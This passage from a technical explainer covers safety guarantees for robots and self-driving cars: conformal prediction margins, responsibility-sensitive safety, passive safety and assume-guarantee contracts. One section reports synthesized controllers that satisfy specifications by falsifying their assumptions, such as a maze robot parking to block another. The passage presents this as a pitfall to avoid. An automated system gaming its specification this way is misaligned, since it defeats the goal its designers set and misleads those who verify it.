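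Lower failure rates require more data. For 1%, the designer needs at least 99 encounters, and with exactly 99 the margin is the largest error among them. For one in a million, the minimum is 999,999.

### What the probability averages over

The 10% is an average over possible sets of recorded encounters as well as over new encounters. If many designers each recorded 99 encounters and calculated a margin, 10% of new encounters across all the designers would exceed the margin. But any one designer's sample may be unrepresentative, and about 6% of designers would have a margin that fails in more than 15% of encounters.

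*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) therefore uses a version of the guarantee that holds, with a stated confidence, for the one dataset a designer has. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is at most 10%, a designer with 99 encounters would take the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

The probability also averages over different kinds of people. If one person in ten is a child who runs, the margin can hold for every adult, fail for every child, and still meet the 10% target.

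Statisticians call the required resemblance *exchangeability*, which means that the old and new encounters are equally probable in any order. A new site or sensor can break exchangeability, and so can the margin itself, because the margin changes how the robot drives.

### A margin that changes the errors

If the robot kept no margin during the 99 recorded encounters, it will slow down earlier and pass farther away once it has one. People respond to this, so the prediction errors change too. Such a change in others' behaviour, caused by a change in the robot's own controller, is called an *interaction-driven distribution shift*. A new margin computed from new recordings changes the robot's driving again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*.

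Suppose that each recalibration gives, in metres,

next margin = 0.4 + 0.5 × current margin.

Starting from zero, the margins are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 m, and they settle at 0.8 m, which is just large enough to cover the errors it causes. The earlier margins are too small for the behaviour they cause. For example, a robot driving with a margin of 0.4 m needs 0.6 m. Starting from 2 m, the margins are 1.4, 1.1 and 0.95 m, each larger than necessary.

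With a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the margins are 0.4, 0.88, 1.46 and 2.15 m. They keep growing with each recalibration because each increase disturbs people enough to require an even larger one.

The slope can also be negative, because people may swerve more when a robot passes close to them. Suppose the next margin, in metres, is 1.9 − 0.5 × the current margin. From errors recorded with a 2 m margin, the designer calculates that 0.9 m is enough. But if the designer adopts 0.9 m, the robot passes closer, people swerve more, and the robot needs 1.45 m. The 0.9 m margin is too small because the recordings, though accurate, showed how people react to a more distant robot.

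### Allowing for the next change in advance

In November 2025, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues published a method for this problem, as did Binny and Dixit. Both methods recalibrate repeatedly but differ in when their guarantees apply.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues begin with a margin large enough to be safe and account for the effect of each change before making it. Let r be the current margin, q the margin that the latest recordings call for, and r′ the next margin. They require

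r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the prediction error can grow for each metre of change in the margin. It is the product of two sensitivities: how much the robot's plan changes with the margin, and how much other agents' motion changes with the robot's plan. When q is below r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In the last example, with r = 2, q = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, this gives 1.27 m, exactly what the robot needs once people have reacted to the change.

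The guarantee holds after every update, even if the margins never settle, provided that the planner can find a path that respects the margin. The proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below 1/3. The confidence applies to one update at a time. The case studies allow a 5% chance that any one calibration is misleading, so adding these chances over 20 updates gives 100%, which provides no assurance about all the updates together.

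The method depends on κ being a true upper limit, which is hard to justify where two agents have to settle who goes first. In the aisle, a slight change in the robot's speed can decide whether the person walks on or waits, and after a few seconds those outcomes are metres apart. The robot's plan can also jump, from passing in front to passing behind, and no moderate κ covers such jumps. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for other agents' sensitivity grows so fast with the planning horizon that it soon becomes overly conservative. They suggest estimating the sensitivities from data instead, though this lowers confidence somewhat.

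Their first case study simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away more strongly as the car came closer. The researchers deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. With 1,000 runs per update and a 90% target, the margin shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 in the simulation's distance units, and coverage stayed at the target. When the researchers adopted each newly calibrated margin outright, the pedestrian almost always left it in the early rounds. Coverage recovered only as the margin settled. Margins based on a single calibration were smaller, about 0.54, and almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path.

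The second study put one quadcopter among five others. The margin fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one update and to 1.02 m after five, which let the quadcopter make better progress towards its goal. No collisions occurred with this method or with the simpler ones. The researchers explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in training, so their behaviour changed little. The study used κ = 0.6, which is too large for the convergence proof to apply, but the margin still settled.

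### Iterating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit start with no margin. They run the robot, calculate a margin for each step of the forecast, and move part of the way towards it:

next margin = (1 − γ) × current margin + γ × newly calibrated margin.

They repeat this until the margin hardly changes. If a change in the margin always causes a smaller change in the next margin, the process converges to a single *fixed point*, where the robot's driving and people's reactions no longer change. The probability guarantee applies only at this fixed point.

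Moving part of the way prevents some oscillations. With a slope of −1.2, full steps swing farther from the fixed point each time, but with γ = 0.8 the distance shrinks by about a quarter per step. With a slope of +1.2, the margin grows even with partial steps, though more slowly.

They tested four methods in simulated two-vehicle and three-vehicle encounters, with 200 test runs each. One vehicle used the margins in the two-vehicle test, and all three did in the three-vehicle test. The last method also retrained the predictor in each round.

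| | No margin | Calibrated once | Iterated | Iterated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles: collisions | 43% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Outside margin (15% permitted) | – | 0.3% | 12.35% | 4.1% |
| Reached goal safely | 57% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 97% |
| Three vehicles: collisions | 35.17% | 2.33% | 1% | 0% |
| Outside margin (10% permitted) | – | 40.4% | 11.03% | 7.1% |
| Reached goal safely | 24.5% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 97% |

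Calibrating once made the margin much too wide with two vehicles and much too narrow with three, so a designer can't assume that ignoring people's reactions will err on the safe side. Retraining the predictor seems to help most in the harder case, probably because it reduces the prediction errors instead of only adjusting the margin to allow for them.

With three vehicles, plain iteration met the stopping rule after four rounds. When Binny and Dixit let it continue, the margins started to change again, which they take as a sign that the fixed point is unstable. A small change between two rounds therefore does not prove that the process has converged. With two vehicles, plain iteration began with collisions in 42.5% of runs, so a designer would have to do the early rounds in simulation and then show that real people react the same way.

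*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) contrasts both approaches with adaptive methods, which adjust the margin as errors occur and guarantee only a long-run average failure rate. Under such a guarantee, a robot could fail in 100 encounters in a row and still meet the target if it failed rarely enough in the next 900.

Cherenson and Panagou's own method gives teams of cooperating robots guarantees that hold after every update. Robots on the same mission influence one another, so a mission with five robots does not count as five independent trials. The method therefore gives each mission a single score. If one of the five robots is allowed to exceed its error bound, the mission's score is the second largest of the five robots' scores. The robots calculate the scores and margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without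 a central computer.

### When the surroundings change

Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. People may cross a warehouse aisle differently at the end of a shift, and drivers behave differently in fog. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, assume that the robot can measure an indicator of such changes, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a generative neural network to produce typical prediction errors for each value of the indicator. During operation, the robot measures the indicator, generates a new set of synthetic errors and calculates its margin from them. It then enlarges the margin to allow for differences between synthetic and real errors.

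The researchers simulated a car meeting two other agents in a two-lane corridor. The measurement was how fast the others drifted sideways. They trained the network on five altered environments and tested it on those and five intermediate ones. The other agents stayed inside the enlarged margins at the 90% target rate in all ten environments, and the car was almost always safe. Margins from a single fixed dataset led to frequent safety violations when the car followed one plan to the end. Using synthetic errors without enlarging the margins also led to some violations.

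Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when the margins failed too often, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that a margin holds as often as it should.

The size of the enlargement depends on how different the real errors are from the synthetic ones. Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know this difference without prior knowledge, so they estimate it from test data. If the current conditions are new, they use data from the most similar known conditions. The method may also be too slow, since generating enough errors brought the computation to as much as 0.5 s per step, while the simulation advanced in steps of 0.125 s. Rahaman and colleagues leave changes caused by the robot itself to future work.

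### Controlling the size of errors

A failure rate counts all failures equally, so it is the same whether a person strays 1 cm or 1 m outside the margin in 10% of encounters. *Conformal risk control* limits an average loss instead. If the loss is the distance outside the margin, it averages 1 mm in the first case and 10 cm in the second.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to set a margin λ in a control barrier function. The barrier condition depends on what the person does next, so the robot can only predict its value. The loss is how far the prediction error exceeds λ. The method chooses the smallest λ that keeps the average past loss at or below α, after giving later records more weight and correcting for limited data. A small neural network then learns to predict λ from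 the current situation, so that the robot is more careful when people are harder to predict.

Turning an average loss into a probability requires a further margin. If the average loss is at most 0.01, the loss can exceed 1 at most 1% of the time, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 0.01. For a 99% guarantee with α = 0.01, the theorem therefore adds at least 1 to λ. This is a large addition in these experiments, where the barrier function is only 1.25 when the robot and the person are 1.5 m apart. The published driving algorithm uses λ without it.

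Like Paudel and Borquez's theorem, the guarantee also covers only one time step, and each head-on test had 80.

In simulated crowds based on recorded pedestrians, a standard barrier function led to collisions in 38.8% of runs. A fixed margin reduced this to 10.2%, but the robot reached its goal in only 31.6% of runs. With the adaptive margin, it collided in 3.0% and reached its goal in 84.8%, but the rate of safety violations was still 53.2%. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot missed the 99% target and attribute this to errors in the network that predicts λ. They add that the method will perform worse if people behave differently from those in the calibration data.

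Using a new margin can cause such a change even without another agent. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller must keep a quantity x at zero or above. The controller's model predicts that a command u changes x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong.

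Suppose calibration uses the constant command −0.1 for 10 s, with x starting anywhere between 0 and 1. In every run x grows, so the system stays safe, and in 90% of runs the model's error is at most 0.62. With this margin in the barrier condition, the controller at x = 0 must choose a command of at least 0.62. The model predicts that this will raise x, but x falls below zero. The model's error is now 1.23, about twice the margin, because the calibration runs used only −0.1. The paper again handles this by limiting how much the error can grow with each update and allowing for that growth in advance.

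### Certifying a filter by counting failures

Another use of conformal prediction is to test a finished controller as a whole. Hu applied it to the learning-aware policy from the previous section, used as a belief-space safety filter. Against a trained deceptive opponent, the filter was safe in 94.3% of 1,000 simulated trials. A filter that considered only the physical state was safe in 77.7%. The belief-space filter also completed its task in 99.8% of trials, compared with 37.6%. (The first of these figures must include some unsafe trials.)

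To certify the filter, Hu drew 20,000 random starting states from the region that the filter classified as safe by a small margin, simulated 10 seconds from each and counted 438 failures, a rate of 2.19%. The true rate could be higher, so the certificate uses 2.66%, a rate at which a sample of 20,000 would contain 438 or fewer failures only about once in 100,000 attempts. The certified safety level is therefore 97.34%.

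Most of these failures happened in the trials mentioned earlier in which the inference hypothesis failed. Only 0.5% of the other trials ended unsafely. Hu therefore trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict whether the robot's inference would stay correct throughout the encounter. In 20,000 new trials, limited to starts where the classifier predicted that it would, there were 107 failures, and the certified level rose to 99.21%. The inference turned out to be wrong in 101 of those failures.

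The higher figure excludes the starts that the classifier rejects, which made up 4.67% of starts in a separate test. For those starts, the system must hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter. If the classifier rejects the same share in use, the overall failure rate is certain to be below the original 2.66% only if this fallback is safe in at least about 59% of the rejected cases. Requiring a larger safety margin at every start is an alternative, but it made the filter reject many more starts for the same certified level.

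Both certificates apply only to encounters with one fixed opponent policy, and Hu says explicitly that they do not cover every opponent the robot might meet. The analysis also assumes that using the filter does not change the distribution of encounters. That is reasonable in a simulation where the filter and the opponent's policy stay fixed, but people can learn how a car behaves and adapt to it. For such cases, Hu points to the two iterative methods from November 2025.

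Hu argues that a certificate against a highly exploitative opponent is still useful, because less aggressive people should cause no more failures. The earlier tests of this policy partly support that, since it failed less often against an ordinary walker than against a deceiver who respected the inference hypothesis. But it failed far more often against a deceiver free to violate the hypothesis. To certify the filter against that kind of deceiver, a designer would have to repeat the 20,000 trials with one, and would probably get a much lower figure.

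## Stating a guarantee that depends on others' conduct

A certificate such as Hu's gives a failure rate against one kind of opponent. After a collision, people also want to know whose fault it was. A designer who cannot guarantee that a robot will avoid every collision may still be able to guarantee that it will never cause one. To do so, the designer must define "cause" exactly, and that definition depends on how everybody else ought to behave.

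### The boxed-in car

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. They argue that a car driving in traffic cannot meet this standard. A car on a highway may have other cars close in front, behind and on both sides, and if one of them steers into it, it has no room to escape. Such positions arise on every highway with more than two lanes, so a car could avoid them only by staying parked.

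The authors, who work at the driving technology company Mobileye, propose *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) instead. It is a mathematical reading of the *duty of care*, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS lets a car make reasonable assumptions about other drivers, and it starts from five rules, which in plain words are:

1. Keep from running into the vehicle ahead.
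2. Never cut in recklessly.
3. Even with right of way, brake for anyone already in your path.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. Prevent any accident that you can, provided that this does not cause a different one.

### Deriving the following distance

Applying the rule against hitting someone from behind requires knowing how much distance to keep. Let the rear car drive at speed v and the front car at speed w. RSS assumes the front car brakes at no more than B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder.

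1. During the response time, the rear car travels at most vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
2. It then needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop.
3. The front car travels at least w²/(2B) before it stops.
4. The gap must cover the difference:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 1 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 21 m while responding and 60.5 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m, so the safe distance is 56.5 m. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m and the safe distance grows to 61.5 m. A rear car that kept only 56.5 m could then hit it at about 6.3 m/s.

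Raising B further makes the assumption harder to break, but it also increases the distance the rear car must keep. With no limit on B, that distance is 81.5 m, as if the front car were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, but IEEE 2846 leaves most of them to the designer. Response time matters even more here. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives 0.3 s as an example, and with that value the distance falls from 56.5 to 34.1 m.

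The derivation compares only the starting gap and the gap after both cars have stopped. Hasuo points out that this comparison depends on b being smaller than B. Suppose a rear car at 30 m/s brakes at 10 m/s² with no delay, while a front car at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of 45 − 40 = 5 m. But the rear car would close 10 m in the first 2 s, before it became the slower one, so the cars collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b for robotic cars because they can brake more effectively than human drivers. A designer who does this needs to check that b is still below B.

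### From one distance to no collisions

When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a *proper response*. The rear car may do anything within its acceleration limit for the time ρ, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than B.

Induction over time proves that these duties prevent collisions. The cars start with a safe gap. If the gap later becomes unsafe, it was safe until that moment, so by the derivation above the proper response prevents contact until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe, and then the same argument applies.

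For cars on several lanes, RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the duty depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards a neighbour beside it must stop drifting, and a car that comes up behind another must brake. Each duty limits only the car's own motion along its own road, so a car with many neighbours can satisfy every duty by obeying the strictest limits. This would not work if a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, because it might have to brake for the car in front at the same time. The barrier-function robots described earlier could face such conflicts when caught between two others.

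Where two routes cross, one usually has priority, and an agent on the other must be able to stop before entering the crossing. If the person in the aisle has priority and keeps to a marked route, a robot that might accelerate at 1.5 m/s² during its response has to brake after about 2.7 s. Under the worst-case assumption that the person may walk at 1.6 m/s in any direction, it has to brake after 2.1 s. RSS lets the robot keep its speed for longer because it does not account for the person turning to walk straight at the robot.

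Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that if all road users follow the rules, no collisions can occur, an outcome they call "utopia". They extend this to road users who cannot see each other. A car leaving a side street may assume that hidden traffic stays below a set speed, and must itself stay below a set speed where others cannot see it. The conclusion also depends on everyone measuring distances correctly and having working brakes.

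### "Not the cause of the accident"

Under RSS, an agent is responsible for an accident if it failed to make its proper response. When no agent's view is blocked, any collision must involve at least one agent that failed to make its proper response.

Hidden road users can break this link. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment. The follower cannot swerve because there is a car beside it, so it hits the stationary vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance. The car that swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision, so neither party to the collision is responsible. RSS could prevent this by making every driver prepare for a stationary vehicle hidden behind the car in front. At 30 m/s, even with braking at 10 m/s², that would require a gap of 45 m,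 and motorway drivers commonly keep much less.

The treatment of pedestrians shows most clearly that a car can hit someone without being to blame under RSS. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, RSS assumes that a standing person may set off in any direction. With a delay of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the person could cover 0.5 m before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. (For somebody running at 10 km/h, the paper gives roughly 15 m, although the same figures work out to about 5 m.) But if a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and the car has a green one, the car may drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits them and RSS does not hold it responsible. A fleet could have many such collisions without being responsible for any of them. A designer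 therefore needs an estimate of how often they happen, such as a probabilistic certificate, as well as a proof about fault.

The rule to avoid accidents where possible softens this. If another agent does not respond properly, the car must look for an evasive manoeuvre that prevents the collision without breaking its duties to anyone else. It does this by predicting that the other agent will keep its present acceleration until it stops, so RSS relies on a single predicted path at the most dangerous moment. The manoeuvre must also stay within the braking limit. In the example above, a car that can brake at 10 m/s² could stop for a child in 20 m, but would take 25 m to avoid surprising the car behind.

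### Objections to RSS

The most serious practical objection is that the rules are incomplete. Each rule needs its own formulas and proof for a particular situation, such as following, merging or crossing, and there are a huge number of situations. Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) object in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* that such specifications are often written one scenario at a time. Hasuo accepts that a comprehensive set would take enormous effort, but replies that a proved rule remains valid, so the collection can only grow.

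Hasuo also recommends using RSS as a safety filter that carries out the proper response when an RSS condition is about to fail. Nobody then has to verify the planner, which may contain neural networks. The filter protects the car in every situation for which a rule exists, so even an incomplete set of rules is useful. In other situations, the car relies on the planner alone, without a guarantee.

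Hasuo names two further weaknesses. When Hasuo wrote, no computer had checked the proofs, so they could contain human errors, especially for complicated roads. Hasuo proposes checking them with interactive theorem provers such as KeYmaera X. The conditions also use measured positions and speeds, which may be wrong. Researchers have worked on rules that tolerate a range of measurement errors, but these rules need a justified bound on the errors.

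According to Hasuo, each RSS rule has to establish that the proper response avoids a collision if others behave responsibly, and that the car itself behaves responsibly while carrying it out. The first claim can be proved as a theorem, but the second can only be argued informally, because "recklessly" and "careful" have no mathematical definition until someone chooses one. Hasuo therefore describes compliance with the formulas as strong evidence of responsible conduct. A court could accept that a car kept its distance of 56.5 m and still find that 8 m/s² was an unreasonable assumption about the car in front.

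### Stopping where others can still avoid the robot

Passive safety requires the robot to be at rest whenever contact occurs. Mitsch and colleagues prove it by assuming only a limit on the other agent's top speed, so they largely avoid having to define reasonable conduct.

This condition places no limit on where the robot stops. The robot can dart in front of a walking person, stop 10 cm away and still satisfy the definition, even if the person then walks into it. Mitsch and colleagues describe this as letting the robot "go kamikaze". In the aisle, a person walking at 1.2 m/s who takes 0.5 s to react and slows at 1.5 m/s² needs 1.08 m to stop. If the robot stops any closer than that, the person cannot avoid a collision by slowing down.

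Passive friendly safety forbids such stops, which is why it raised the separation in the aisle from 3.57 to 5.22 m earlier. The theorem establishes that, whatever the robot and the obstacle do, the robot stays far enough away while moving, and that once the robot has stopped, the obstacle has at least one way to stop without contact. It does not establish that the obstacle will do so, so a person looking at a phone can still walk into the robot.

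The friendly guarantee also depends on where the robot starts. A robot at rest is passively safe anywhere, so the proof of passive safety can begin with the robot at rest in any position. The proof of friendly safety has to assume that nobody is already too close to stop before hitting the robot. Designers who want this guarantee must therefore control where robots start up, for example by keeping them out of doorways and away from blind corners.

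Both guarantees assume that the robot can see in every direction. For robots with a limited view, Mitsch and colleagues define *passive orientation safety*, which makes the robot responsible only for obstacles that were in its field of view when it chose its path, but requires it to be able to stop before leaving the area it could see. On a curve of radius r, a robot with a field of view of γ radians leaves that area after travelling γr. With a 90-degree view and a radius of 1 m, this distance is 1.57 m. The robot in the aisle needs 1.05 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, so it may take that curve at full speed. With a radius of 0.5 m, it would have only 0.79 m and would need to slow down first.

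Anything outside a robot's view must keep clear of the robot. Two robots driving side by side, each seeing only a narrow strip ahead, can therefore both meet the definition and still collide when their paths cross. Mitsch and colleagues note that collisions cannot happen if every agent takes responsibility for the full 180 degrees in front of it.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Each of these guarantees has the form of an *assume-guarantee contract*, which pairs what an agent assumes about its surroundings with what it guarantees as long as the assumption holds. The assumption is necessary because some goals are impossible without it. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) gives the example of a robot that must not share a lane with a human. A program for constructing the robot's controller will report that none exists, because the human can always move into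 the robot's lane.

Phan-Minh and colleagues propose contracts for whole vehicles. They call a group of agents *compatible* if each agent's guarantee lies within what every other agent assumes. For example, a front car that guarantees to brake at no more than 10 m/s² is incompatible with a rear car that assumes the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car's gap can be up to 5 m too short, so the two can collide even if both keep their guarantees. Neither is to blame under the contracts, because an action is *blameworthy* only if it violates the agent's own guarantee and thereby makes another agent's assumption false. The fault lies with whoever allowed the two vehicles to share a road without comparing their contracts.

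The contracts also rank goals to determine which ones a car gives up when it cannot meet them all. In one ranking, safety comes before avoiding deadlock, which comes before obeying the law. A car stuck behind debris may then cross a solid line if it can do so safely. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) takes a more centralised approach, in which a coordinating program authorises each vehicle's movements so that the contracts together keep the whole system within the traffic rules.

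Compatible contracts do not determine which car goes first. In the debris example, one car can pass the debris or wait, and an oncoming car can keep its speed or accelerate. The plans work if the oncoming car keeps its speed while the other passes, or accelerates while the other waits. The cars collide if the oncoming car accelerates while the other passes. Phan-Minh and colleagues find two equilibria, as in the crossing game, even though each car knows the other's ranking. They suggest resolving the ambiguity with a message, a convention, or caution on both sides.

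Agents can also disagree about the facts. In another of their examples, two cars approach a yellow traffic light. One expects it to turn red and slows down, while the other correctly expects it to stay yellow and drives on. Each assumes the other has made the same prediction, and they collide. A contract for real vehicles therefore has to include assumptions about perception as well as conduct.

### Guarantees that wait for each other

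Suppose a robot guarantees to stay out of a crossing as long as a forklift does, and the forklift guarantees to stay out as long as the robot does. These guarantees do not ensure that both stay out. If both vehicles drive in at the same moment, neither has broken its guarantee, because the condition in each has failed. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe such mutual dependence as a known source of unsound proofs.

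A contract of the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" can also count as met when the robot is the first to break the arrangement. Suppose the robot enters the crossing after 2 s and the forklift after 3 s. Over the whole run, the forklift did not stay out, so the robot's assumption failed and its contract still counts as met. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, fix this by requiring the guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption. Both vehicles must then be out of the crossing at the start, and if both have stayed out up to some step, each must also stay out at the next one, so neither ever enters first. The revised contracts are safe, but they keep the crossing empty forever, so the designer still has to add a rule for who may use it.

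Continuous motion has no next step, and the circle can reappear there. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, give a counterexample. A quantity x starts at zero and changes at a rate equal to the cube root of an input w. As long as w is zero, x stays at zero, so the component meets the contract "if the input stays at zero, so does the output". Now connect the output to the input, so that w = x. The equation becomes

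ẋ = x^(1/3),

and x = 0 is one solution, but x = (2t/3)^(3/2) is another. In the second, x is zero at the start and positive at every later time. There is no first moment at which x is positive, so no moment at which either side broke the contract before the other.

Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud require *strong satisfaction*: the guarantee must continue to hold for some positive time, however short, after the assumption last held. They prove that this makes feedback safe when the permitted set of outputs includes its boundary. One way to achieve it is for agents to guarantee a stricter limit than they assume of others. For example, robots could guarantee to drive at no more than 1.5 m/s but assume only that others stay below 1.6 m/s. This works if their speed cannot jump by 0.1 m/s or more.

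The same circularity can go unnoticed when a guarantee is stated in ordinary language. In Phan-Minh and colleagues' axioms for the road, each agent assumes that others will not make a collision inevitable and guarantees that it will not do so itself. Suppose two identical robots approach a crossing at the same speed and from the same distance. Just before their last chance to brake, either could still prevent the collision. If each drives on because the other can still stop, the collision becomes inevitable, yet one could argue that neither robot's own action made it so.

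Passive safety avoids this problem because the robot's duty depends only on positions, speeds and a speed limit, not on whether the other agent fulfills its own. A passively safe robot never makes contact while moving, and a collision requires at least one moving agent, so two such robots cannot collide. RSS similarly ties each duty to a measurable distance and to the moment that distance became unsafe.

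### Meeting a specification by making the other agent fail

*Reactive synthesis* is the automatic construction of a controller from a formal specification, usually of the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". Such a statement is true whenever the assumptions are false, so a controller can satisfy it by making them false, which may be easier than meeting the guarantees. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured, and who can keep the promise without winning by injuring a player.

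*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows a synthesis tool doing the equivalent. Two robots share a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells at both ends, so a robot can change rows only in the middle. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners, and so never blocks the middle forever. A sensible controller would wait for the other robot to pass and then cross.

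The tool instead produced a controller that waits for the other robot to move to the upper row, drives into the lower left corner and stays there. The other robot can then never return to that corner, which makes the assumption false. The specification therefore counts as met, even though the controlled robot never reaches its upper left goal. If the other robot hesitates at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead.

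This also happens on physical machines. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a model forklift sometimes stopped and did not move again. The engineers traced the controller's moves back to the specification, found the cause and corrected it. That controller had 80 states, but later versions were too large to inspect by hand.

Majumdar and colleagues also require a controller to be *non-conflicting*, meaning that the other agent must still be able to fulfil the assumptions made about it, whatever has happened so far. Observing a single run cannot establish this, because the requirement also concerns what the other agent could have done. Their algorithm checks the requirement during synthesis, and its running time grows with the square of the number of states, as in the ordinary method.

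A designer can also choose assumptions that the controller cannot falsify, which *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls *ensurable*. Bloem and colleagues describe a test for them that swaps the roles and checks whether the other agent could satisfy the assumption against every possible controller.

The role-swapping test rules out some natural contracts for robots. For example, if a robot guarantees not to touch anyone who stays at least 0.5 m away, it can escape that obligation by driving to within 0.5 m of a person. Assuming a limit on the person's speed is better because people control their own speed. But a robot that startles someone into running has helped to break the limit its guarantee depends on. The test would not detect this, since the person could in principle have kept walking.

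### Assumptions that never hold

A contract can also be meaningless because its assumptions contradict each other. If a designer assumes that a person both keeps a constant velocity and slows down to give way, no person can satisfy the assumption, so every controller meets the contract and passes verification, including one that accelerates towards people. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) calls a contract consistent if every permitted input has at least one output that satisfies the guarantee. An inconsistent contract is easier to notice than contradictory assumptions, because no controller can meet it and the design fails visibly. A reviewer should therefore ask for at least one complete encounter in which all the assumptions hold, and check that the verification rejects a deliberately bad controller.

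An assumption that is cautious in one guarantee can make another trivial. In Mitsch and colleagues' model for passive safety, an obstacle can change its velocity instantly. That is a cautious assumption for proving that the robot can avoid the obstacle. But friendly safety requires that the obstacle can avoid the robot, and an obstacle that can stop instantly always has room to do so. Every stop by the robot would then count as friendly, even one a centimetre from a running person. They therefore gave the obstacle a reaction time and limited braking for that part of the proof.

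More often an assumption holds most of the time and then fails. In Cosner and colleagues' study of drivers, 8% of the recorded behaviour violated the limits of an even split, so a guarantee that assumes equal shares does not cover that behaviour. The designer decides what the robot does next. In *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), the controller may do anything once the environment has broken the assumptions made about it. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that must work for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 or more arrive, the system could stop serving planes altogether and still be correct.

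One remedy is to assume less about the environment. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) take a specification that no controller can meet and compute an assumption that makes it achievable. Their algorithm first forbids as few of the environment's moves as possible, then adds conditions that the environment must not avoid certain other moves forever. The resulting assumption restricts only the environment and is meant to be as weak as possible, though finding the smallest set of added conditions is computationally hard. The algorithm derives the assumption from what the controller needs rather than from how people behave, so even a weak assumption can be unrealistic.

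Another remedy is to specify what the robot still guarantees after an assumption fails. Bloem and colleagues review methods that tolerate a limited number of violations if there is enough time to recover between them, and others that keep the damage in proportion to the violation. For the robot in the aisle, the separation of 5.22 m already provides a second level of protection. While the robot stops, it travels 1.05 m, and the discs touch at 0.6 m, which leaves 3.57 m for the person to cover in 1.2 s. The robot will therefore be at rest before contact even if the person runs at just under 3 m/s. Its designer could state the guarantee in levels, all of which assume that the sensors and brakes work as specified:

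| What the person does | What the robot guarantees |
|---|---|
| Moves at up to 1.6 m/s, reacts within 0.5 s and then slows at 1.5 m/s² or more | No contact |
| Moves at just under 3 m/s or less, and need not react | The robot is at rest at any contact |
| Moves faster | The robot brakes fully, but may still be moving at contact |

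## Checking the assumptions in tests and on the road

Each row of that table begins with something that the person is assumed to do. We can check whether people really do it using tests and road records, and several crashes of driverless cars show what can happen when they don't.

### A left turn in San Francisco

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was heading east on Geary Boulevard in San Francisco. It had a green light and began an *unprotected left turn*, which crosses oncoming traffic with no signal to stop that traffic. A Toyota Prius was coming the other way at about 40 mph, in a lane for buses and right turns with a 25 mph limit. If the Prius had turned right, it would have entered the same street as the Cruise car.

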